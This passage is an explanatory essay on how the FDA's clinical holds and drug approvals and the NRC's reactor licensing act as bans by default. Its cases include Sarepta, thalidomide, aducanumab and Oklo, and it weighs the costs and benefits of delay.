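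A later FDA analysis by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues looked more closely at manufacturing. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds* examined applications from June 2016 to June 2021 and classified the quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research INDs on hold. Academic and other research sponsors accounted for more of these holds, but the abstract does not give the number of applications from each group, so the counts do not show that research sponsors made mistakes more often.

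Since then, holds have risen at the drug center and fallen at the biologics center. At the drug center, Pink Sheet counted 198 holds in 2012, 234 in 2018 and 380 in fiscal year 2022, of which 259 were full and 121 partial. At the biologics center, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. The share of the center's applications on hold fell from 26 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4 percent by the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024).

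A Wall Street Journal review found a much higher total, an average of 664 halts a year from 2017 to 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). Even Pink Sheet's highest figures for each center add up to only 622, so the two outlets must have counted differently, perhaps one counting trials and the other applications.

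Christopher Joneckis, an official at the biologics center, credited the fall in its rate of clinical holds to earlier meetings with sponsors, better training and new procedures for imposing holds. If he is right, some of the earlier holds were over problems that a conversation could have solved. Two members of Congress made a similar complaint in 2023. Peter Marks, who then ran the center, attributed the high number of holds to more trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications missing key information, but he also said the center's workload was a factor.

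Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official now at a law firm, was more critical. He told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold after three to five rounds of questions. He also said there was a suspicion that reviewers use questions to gain time because the deadline is so short. Neither he nor Pink Sheet gave figures, but reviewers do have an incentive to do this, because a reviewer who has not finished by day 30 must either let the trial begin or find grounds for a hold, and missing information is one of those grounds.

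### Who finds out about a hold

The public usually learns of a hold only if the sponsor announces it. Pink Sheet could list individual cases because companies had disclosed them, but it needed a freedom-of-information request to get some of its totals. The National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* advises companies to treat a hold as material non-public information under securities law and decide whether they need to disclose it. Any such duty to disclose is owed to investors, and a university or a privately owned company may have no shareholders to warn.

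The holds people hear about therefore probably over-represent publicly traded companies. Outsiders also tend to read the FDA's reasons in the sponsor's words. Another company testing a similar drug, and the patients in its trial, may not learn that the agency has found a danger. Sponsors can fairly object that a hold letter can reveal how they make a drug, but a summary that left out manufacturing details would presumably meet most of that objection.

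The FDA has been more open about marketing applications, and has published some of the complete response letters in which it declines to approve a drug in its present form. But it seems to have stopped publishing them in late 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

### Sarepta, July 2025

In one prominent case, involving Sarepta Therapeutics, the FDA announced a hold itself. Sarepta sells Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. By June 2025, two teenage boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and that month Sarepta stopped shipping it for patients who cannot walk. A 51-year-old man then died of liver failure after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy in a Phase 1 trial for another disease, limb-girdle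 muscular dystrophy.

Sarepta (2025) said it told the FDA on June 20 that the man's condition was life-threatening, and on July 3 that he had died. On July 18 the FDA put the company's limb-girdle trials on hold, citing an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. The hold stopped little, because Sarepta had already finished dosing in the man's trial. According to Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation, the company had also said two days earlier that it was pausing its other limb-girdle programs, except for one that had finished dosing. Doctors give the therapy only once, so the existing participants could not be taken off it.

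Elevidys was more urgent, because patients who could walk were still receiving it. But the FDA had already approved it, and a clinical hold applies only to investigational use. So on the same day as the hold, the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments voluntarily, and the company refused. The FDA had the same concern about liver failure in both cases, but its hold suspended the trials, while its request to stop shipments was only advisory.

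The FDA had stronger powers over Elevidys, but they were slow or open to challenge. According to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025), the FDA can take a drug off the market, but the process can last months or even years, so it usually asks instead, and companies almost always agree. Elevidys had full approval for patients who could walk, and an investor quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Future Increasingly Uncertain as FDA Eyes New Study for Elevidys* said that withdrawing that approval would require formal notice, an opportunity for a hearing and perhaps litigation. For patients who could not walk, approval was conditional on further evidence and easier to withdraw. pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use* adds that the FDA could have ordered a recall, but that Sarepta could have challenged the order in court,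 where the agency would have had to justify it.

In a letter to patients on July 19, Sarepta (2025) said it had refused the FDA's request to stop shipping because there was no new safety information about patients who could walk, and the choice should remain with them, their families and their doctors. Two days later it agreed to pause all US shipments temporarily from the end of July 22, in a second letter published by the patient organisation PPMD (2025). The company had lawfully kept shipping for four days after the FDA asked it to stop.

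On July 28 the FDA reversed itself and said that patients who can walk could receive Elevidys again, after concluding that the therapy did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* found this puzzling, because that death was not among the three that had prompted the request, and suggested that opposition from patients had played a part. But none of those three patients could walk, which gives some support to the distinction Sarepta had drawn.

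The FDA later approved new labeling, submitted by Sarepta, that restricts Elevidys to patients who can walk and carries the agency's most prominent type of warning, for liver failure. The agency also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year after treatment.

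## How does drug approval keep a product off the market?

The FDA struggled to stop Sarepta's shipments because it had already approved the therapy. Before approval, a company cannot sell a drug until the agency acts. Congress made that the rule in 1962. For the previous 24 years, a new drug could go on sale if the agency missed a deadline.

### The 60-day clock

In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early anti-infective drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann recounts that the company had tested the product for taste and colour but not for safety, because no law required safety testing. The deaths that followed revived a stalled bill, which U.S. Congress (1938) passed as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

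Under the Act, a company had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, to no later than the 180th day. To refuse the application, officials had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before it took effect.

The Act already required the company to show that its drug was safe. Officials could refuse an application because the tests were inadequate, because the results did not show the drug to be safe, or because they had too little information to decide. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* is therefore wrong to say that the government had to prove a drug dangerous. But if officials did not act in time, the company could sell the drug.

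Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. Within weeks she received an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and sleeping pills looked easy. About a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, a number of them half-time. On the 59th day after an application arrived, they got a reminder to check that a letter had gone out if there was cause for concern. Kelsey understood that a drug had once got through because nobody sent a letter.

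She and her colleagues dealt with the deadline by declaring the thalidomide application incomplete. They had to list specific deficiencies, and the 60 days restarted when Merrell supplied more information. This happened several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

The first round of review found problems in every part of the file. The chemist, who could read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed thalidomide very poorly, so their survival at large doses was weak evidence that it was safe. Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports were testimonials and that the company claimed much more for the drug than the reports supported.

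In early 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful, possibly permanent nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. A pregnant woman might take a mild sedative for months, so Kelsey asked for evidence that this was safe for the child. Merrell had only a study of use late in pregnancy and was unwilling to do another. It offered a warning on the label instead. Merrell had hoped to sell the drug for Christmas 1960, apparently the high season for sedatives, but it was still unapproved in November 1961. That month, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application in March 1962.

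Kelsey admitted that the news surprised her. Her objections had been theoretical and rested largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Her case is a good argument for making companies prove safety, since she could not have proved danger from anything in the file. But her delay also worked because other countries had not delayed. Doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with the deformities only after large numbers of women had taken it. If every country had waited, the warning would have had to come from studies that Merrell did not want to run.

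The ban on sales did not stop Merrell from giving thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials. The doctors gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann estimates that about 17 American babies had limb defects from thalidomide, and that about ten of these cases were connected with the trials. In the other cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

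### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill was short of support until he and his staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), changed the default by requiring a new drug's application to be "approved," rather than just "effective," before the company could sell the drug. The FDA had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the drug or offer a hearing on whether it was approvable. If the agency did neither, the company could go to court over the delay, but it still could not sell the drug.

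The amendments also required companies to show that a drug works, so even a harmless drug cannot lawfully be sold without "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. This means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Under the current *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, one such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

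To close the gap that Merrell had used, Congress let the FDA require reports of animal tests before any human trial and generally required doctors to get their subjects' consent. The system of trial applications and clinical holds grew out of these changes.

Drugs already on sale had to meet the effectiveness test too. Panels of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 4,000 drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, and found that about 70 percent of the claims for them lacked substantial evidence. Manufacturers fought many of the withdrawals that followed. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's practice of refusing a hearing to a company that could not point to any evidence of the required kind.

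### From the last trial to a decision

Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 trials up to a few hundred, and Phase 3 trials several hundred to several thousand. The company then files a new drug application with the results, the proposed label and a description of how it makes the drug. Kelsey thought the thalidomide application had filled four volumes, each the size of a big-city phone book. By the time of her interview, applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes.

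The statute still gives the FDA 180 days, but in practice the agency works to goals it negotiates with the industry, which has paid fees towards the cost of reviews since 1992. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the usual goal is a decision within ten months of the end of a 60-day initial check, or within six months if the drug would significantly improve on existing treatment. Missing a goal embarrasses the agency, but the drug remains unapproved until the agency approves it.

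A shortage of reviewers therefore hurts companies as well as the FDA. In November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Such a shortage makes a quick review more valuable. Merck got one for its cholesterol pill Lipfendra, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 under a voucher program that Fidler (2026, *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*) calls controversial.

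The FDA must refuse an application if the safety tests are inadequate, if they show the drug to be unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell whether it is safe. It must also refuse if the factory's methods cannot keep the drug pure and consistent, if substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking, if the label is misleading, or if required patent information is missing. Only one of these grounds involves a finding that the drug is dangerous, and most of the others are failures by the company to prove something.

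Before formally refusing an application, the FDA sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems that prevent approval. (In a clinical hold, "complete response" refers to the sponsor's reply to the agency.) The company can withdraw the application, or correct the problems and resubmit. The FDA aims to review a resubmission within two months if the corrections are minor and six months if they are larger. If the FDA has asked for another Phase 3 trial, the company may need several years before it can resubmit.

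A company that thinks the FDA is wrong can ask for a hearing instead. Under *Refusal to approve an application* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), the company makes this request after receiving the letter, and the FDA then issues formal notice of the proposed refusal. The hearing must normally start within 90 days after the deadline for accepting it, and the FDA must decide within 90 days of the date it set for final briefs. The company can then appeal a refusal to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The refusal stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

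A complete response letter, like a hold letter, lists problems and invites an answer. But a hold takes away permission the sponsor had, or would have had on day 30, while a company that receives a complete response letter never had permission to sell the drug.

### Opening the letters

For decades the public mostly learned what was in these letters from the companies that received them. HMP Global Learning Network cites a 2015 FDA analysis which found that companies left 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness out of their public statements. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies didn't mention it 40 percent of the time.

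In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, which it called radical transparency. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that all the letters concerned products the FDA had later approved and that most were already on its website. The second release, in September, was a much bigger change because it contained 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which outsiders had never been able to read (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*). The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly, with company names left in and trade secrets taken out, but that promise had apparently lapsed by late 2026.

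### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses on less complete evidence. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The approval is conditional. The company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval by a quicker procedure if that trial fails. In the meantime the company can sell the drug, usually at full price.

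A drug can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a large trial in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Both drugs had conventional approvals, so this was not a failure of the accelerated pathway.

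The follow-up trials have a mixed record. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 cancer uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, but only 43 percent had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. In some cases the FDA had accepted another surrogate as confirmation.

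Withdrawal can also take a long time. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019 and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the drug kept its approval until April 2023. Under a conditional permission, the company earns revenue during any delay, whereas under the ordinary ban it loses by waiting. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, which removes one cause of delay.

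### How much the outside advisers matter

Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts, usually including a patient or consumer representative, to discuss the drug in public and vote. The vote is advisory, so the FDA can disregard it. Even if the committee votes in favour, the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare the committee's vote with the agency's eventual action in 298 cases, and the two agreed in 88 percent. When they disagreed about a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it against the committee's advice. By November 2022 the agency had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that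 a committee had voted against, and had not approved 5 of the 147 that a committee had supported.

The FDA was less defiant than those 20 approvals suggest. The median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, long enough for a company to produce new data. Within a year of a negative vote, the agency had approved only 8 of 66 drugs. But it rarely consulted the advisers again before approving a drug they had rejected, so they usually could not say whether the new data had changed their minds. In a few cases it clearly overrode them. The committees on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib wanted to wait for trial results, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in.

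Kanter, who commented on the study, told RAPS that the FDA seemed to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs. She thought this could be acceptable if the public wanted faster access and would tolerate more risk, but deeply concerning if it resulted from industry influence.

The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers also doesn't show how much they influence it, because they may persuade the agency or only predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency decides when to consult them. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59 percent to 6 percent in about a decade. By consulting committees less often, the agency can avoid some awkward votes, but it still holds others. In July 2026, after a contentious meeting, a committee decided that Capricor had not proved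 the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients, as Fidler (2026) reported in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known break with its advisers was over Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two nearly identical Phase 3 trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Later data showed that high-dose patients in one trial declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo, but high-dose patients in the other did not.

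In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial, in light of the other one, could count as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the agency nevertheless gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, which the agency now considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that basis for approval. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who also worked on the Daval study.

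The FDA could defend its accelerated approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, on the grounds that patients had few options, that accelerated approval exists for drugs whose benefit is still uncertain, and that Biogen had to run another trial. But the agency gave Biogen until 2030 to finish that trial, and the drug caused brain swelling or small bleeds in many of the patients on the high dose, usually without symptoms.

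Limited insurance coverage ultimately restricted the use of aducanumab. Biogen first set the price at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people could afford it otherwise. The weak approval did less damage than it might have because Medicare made its own decision about coverage. Biogen gave the drug up in January 2024 and stopped the confirmatory trial, so nobody will learn from that trial whether the advisers were right. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study that found only six approvals after a negative vote from 2017 to 2022, so such approvals are unusual.

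### What does the ban cost?

The most famous estimate comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the prescription market, fitted it to the years before the 1962 law, and projected it forward. The model predicted roughly 40 new drugs a year, but the actual number was about 16. Peltzman then used prescription data to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the money the law had saved them on useless drugs. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug purchases.

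Fewer new drugs were introduced after 1962, but it is hard to establish how much of the drop the law caused. Introductions had already been falling for several years, and a model fitted to the boom years will predict too many new drugs if the easy discoveries are running out. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) tried to separate the two causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which at first had no such effectiveness rule. Research productivity fell in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States. This suggests that the law raised the cost of a new drug considerably but did not cause the whole decline.

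Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins criticised his method in the same journal in 1975. He inferred what a drug is worth from how much of it people buy, which depends on doctors finding out fairly quickly when a drug doesn't work. The National Academy panels' findings give some reason to doubt that they did, since companies had been selling some of those drugs for over twenty years. A defender of Peltzman could answer that a drug may still have helped patients even if a claim on its label was unproven.

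Other critics of the FDA have estimated how many lives are lost when approval is delayed. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared American and British medicine in the 1970s and found that many drugs reached American patients years after British ones. He estimated, for example, that practolol, a beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart), could save 10,000 American lives a year among heart attack survivors. A large American trial of another beta blocker, propranolol, later supported the idea that these drugs save lives after a heart attack. Over about two years, 7.2 percent of patients on propranolol died, against 9.8 percent on placebo.

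However, the results of that trial came out only in 1981, and the FDA approved a beta blocker for heart-attack survivors the same year. Part of the loss that critics blame on the regulator therefore came from the time it took to find out that the drugs worked. Wardell was broadly right about beta blockers as a class, but a regulator has to approve each drug individually, and his example, practolol, turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its British manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

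Dale Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), published in the Cato Institute's journal, estimates that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the FDA's extra strictness compared with other countries saved perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The first range is wide because Gieringer had to guess how many lives each late drug would have saved, and a few very good drugs account for most of the total. But even the lowest estimate of deaths from delay exceeds the highest estimate of lives saved by strictness, so the comparison deserves an answer, especially since the victims of delay are hard to identify and rarely complain to Congress.

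### Strict for some diseases, lax for others

A single approval standard can be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Conventional trials set the risk of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5 percent. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the best threshold for each disease by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between about 24 and 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, it was a little over 1 percent, stricter than current practice.

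These numbers depend on the assumed harm of a useless drug and on how often the drugs in trials work. They are also calculated as if the decision were final, although a company can run another trial and the FDA can withdraw a drug. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and the FDA already does something similar informally when it accepts smaller trials or surrogate endpoints for deadly diseases.

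Approved drugs fairly often turn out to have safety problems. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), and 71 of them, or 32 percent, later needed a new safety warning or left the market. Only three were withdrawn, so the usual remedy was to give doctors better information. Such problems were nearly twice as common among products that the FDA had approved shortly before a review deadline. This may be because difficult applications take longer to review, but it also fits the suspicion that deadlines lead reviewers to settle doubts in favour of approval, even when a drug would not be approved automatically if the deadline passed.

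### The evidence that approval creates

Often nobody knows that a drug is good until someone has run a large trial, and companies run those trials mainly because they cannot sell the drug without them. Estimates of delay usually leave this out, because they start with a drug known to be good and count the people who had to wait for it. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes products that had looked promising in Phase 2. In Phase 3, 21 of the 22 did not work as hoped, and several were harmful. If companies could have sold these products after Phase 2, many would have had little reason to pay for the larger trial, and patients who could buy the drug would have had little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

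In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter adds an argument about trust. Doctors cannot test drugs themselves, and they have little reason to trust a company's assurances if its competitors can say the same about worse products. Doctors are more willing to prescribe new drugs because they expect the FDA to have kept out the worst ones, and this helps honest companies too. Peltzman's measure would not capture that benefit well, because the benefit was already part of the post-1938 market he was measuring.

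The ban could be narrower. A government could test drugs, publish the results and let patients take unapproved ones at their own risk, roughly as some economists have proposed. It is hard to say who would then pay for the trials. Some companies might do so to obtain a certificate, particularly if insurers refused to cover drugs without one, much as Medicare largely refused to cover aducanumab. But before 1962, when companies could sell drugs without proving that they worked, most of their claims lacked support from good trials.

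## How does nuclear licensing keep a reactor from being built or run?

A power company needs federal permission before it can lay a reactor's foundations, whereas a drug company may build a factory for a drug the FDA has not approved. Once the reactor is finished, the power company still cannot load fuel until the regulator agrees.

### The ban and the standard behind it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to build, own or run a civilian reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five members appointed by the President, decides who gets one. The applicant has to supply enough information for the NRC to find that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define that phrase. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough if it meets all NRC regulations, and the applicant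 has to show that it does.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may weigh cost only when it considers safety measures beyond that level. The FDA has more discretion, because it can approve a dangerous drug for a deadly disease.

Congress and the President have since pushed the NRC to consider benefits too. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told it to license reactors in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025, tells the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. An executive order can't repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC presumably still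 has to ignore those benefits when it decides whether protection is adequate. But the NRC writes the regulations that define adequacy in practice, and the order told it to rewrite nearly all of them.

### Two steps or one

Under the older route, Part 50, a company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design. It applies for an operating licence later, when the design is final and construction is well under way. This suited the 1950s, when engineers were still working out how to build reactors, but it leaves the hardest safety questions until the company has spent most of the money.

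Labour unions objected to this in the case of Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the government's advisory committee said there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a construction permit anyway. The unions argued that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the plant existed. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, reasoning that the company was building at its own risk and that the full safety finding could wait. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

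The NRC created a one-step route, Part 52, in 1989. A combined licence allows a company to build and run the plant, and it settles the design, the site and the emergency plan before construction. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a result the plant must achieve, and nobody may load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has achieved them all. The NRC licensed the third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012 and found in August 2022 that it had met all 398 items on its list. Before fuel loading, opponents can get another hearing only by showing that the plant has missed, or will miss, one of the required results and that the failure matters for safety.

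A combined licence protects the company from a late refusal, but it requires a nearly complete design at the start, and later design changes may need the NRC's approval. The three commercial projects that received permission to build in 2026 all chose construction permits instead.

Both routes were written largely for big reactors cooled by ordinary water. According to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules for any type of reactor. The result, Part 53, relies more on risk analysis and lets developers complete licensing in stages. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* says Part 53 is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026. In June the NRC still had no data on what a review under Part 53 would cost.

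### From application to permit

The staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they accept it and set a schedule. They then send the company written questions, inspect its internal calculations and write a safety evaluation. Other staff prepare the environmental review that NEPA requires.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also examines reactor applications. After the Fermi 1 dispute, Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act and made its reports public. Its advice does not bind the NRC. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that focuses the committee on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Newsroom America's reprint of the agency's announcement. The committee's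 chairman supported the change. The rule should save time on familiar designs, although it will give the NRC more say over which designs count as familiar.

The Act requires a hearing before a construction permit even if nobody objects. Neighbours, states and campaign groups can get a contested hearing if they have a sufficient stake and raise a specific dispute about the application. These hearings often took years. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that is meant to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Hearings will now begin as soon as the agency admits a dispute, instead of after the staff have finished their technical review. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full reasoning.

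Finally, the commissioners decide whether to authorise the permit. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) went through this process for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. It applied in May 2025, and the NRC began its review in July. The staff found in June 2026 that the application met every requirement, and the NRC held a hearing in August and issued the permit in late September. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) gives the review time as 14 months, four fewer than planned. But the TVA already held a separate permit for the site, and the design is partly based on a larger reactor that the NRC knew well.

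### Putting a number on the risk

"Adequate protection" is hard to measure, so the NRC also uses probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. For each event, they work out which safety systems would have to fail for the fuel to overheat, then multiply the event's frequency by the probability of those failures.

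Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. In one of every 1,000 such outages, all the backup generators fail, and in one of every ten of those failures, the crew cannot restore power in time. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000 a year). The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all 95 reactors in the US fleet were exactly at this benchmark, the country could expect about one damaged core a century.

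Multiplying failure rates underestimates the risk when one event can disable several systems together. If two generators each fail one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both should fail together one time in 10,000, but a flood can stop both at once. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima in Japan disabled all but one of the plant's backup generators.

The first big American assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, shows that the method can rank dangers well even when its estimates of total risk are doubtful. A review group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the giant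 pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

The NRC therefore treats the number as one piece of evidence and also requires particular safety features. How much weight the number deserves is still disputed for new designs, which have no operating record to base failure estimates on. The Long Mott plant in Texas will have four gas-cooled reactors that use fuel particles with a protective coating. World Nuclear News's *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) says the coating is supposed to act as containment for each particle, so emergency planning needs to extend only 400 metres from the plant instead of 10 miles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* called the NRC's permit a sign of a "broken" regulator. The dispute is over whether the fuel's calculated behaviour can be trusted enough to do without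 the usual containment building.

### Oklo: refusal without a finding of danger

In March 2020 the start-up Oklo applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a planned reactor in Idaho that would produce only 1.5 megawatts of electricity. The NRC denied the application in January 2022. *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (NRC, 2022) explains the refusal in detail.

The staff noticed large gaps in the application at the start. Normally they would have waited up to about six months for the company to fill them before accepting it. Instead, they accepted the application in June 2020 under a special arrangement that set aside five months to obtain the missing information.

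Oklo and the staff could not resolve two issues: Oklo's own method for choosing the worst accident that could credibly happen, and its claim that the reactor needed no specially classified safety equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. To see how Oklo had reached these conclusions, the staff held public meetings, examined its internal documents and sent formal questions, but they found the answers too general. In December 2020 Oklo asked for a pause, and in July 2021 it submitted two reports on its methods. The staff said these were also conceptual and the revised versions in October added nothing of substance.

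The NRC denied the application "without prejudice", so Oklo could file again with the missing information. Oklo could also have demanded a hearing. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* reports that the agency made no finding on whether the design was safe.

By its own account, the NRC bent its procedure to accept Oklo's application, and the company asked for the pause that took up about half of the review. This is evidence against the view that the agency could not cope with an unusual reactor, though a tiny reactor may well deserve a simpler review than a giant one. The burden of proof was on Oklo, so the staff did not need to identify a danger. The reactor might have been perfectly safe, but it was not built because nobody outside the company could check.

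### Shoreham: a licence that came too late

The Long Island Lighting Company got its permit to build the Shoreham plant, about 60 miles from Manhattan, in 1973. It had originally expected the plant to cost less than $100 million. While the company was building the plant, the accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to require a workable emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles of a reactor before the reactor could run at full power.

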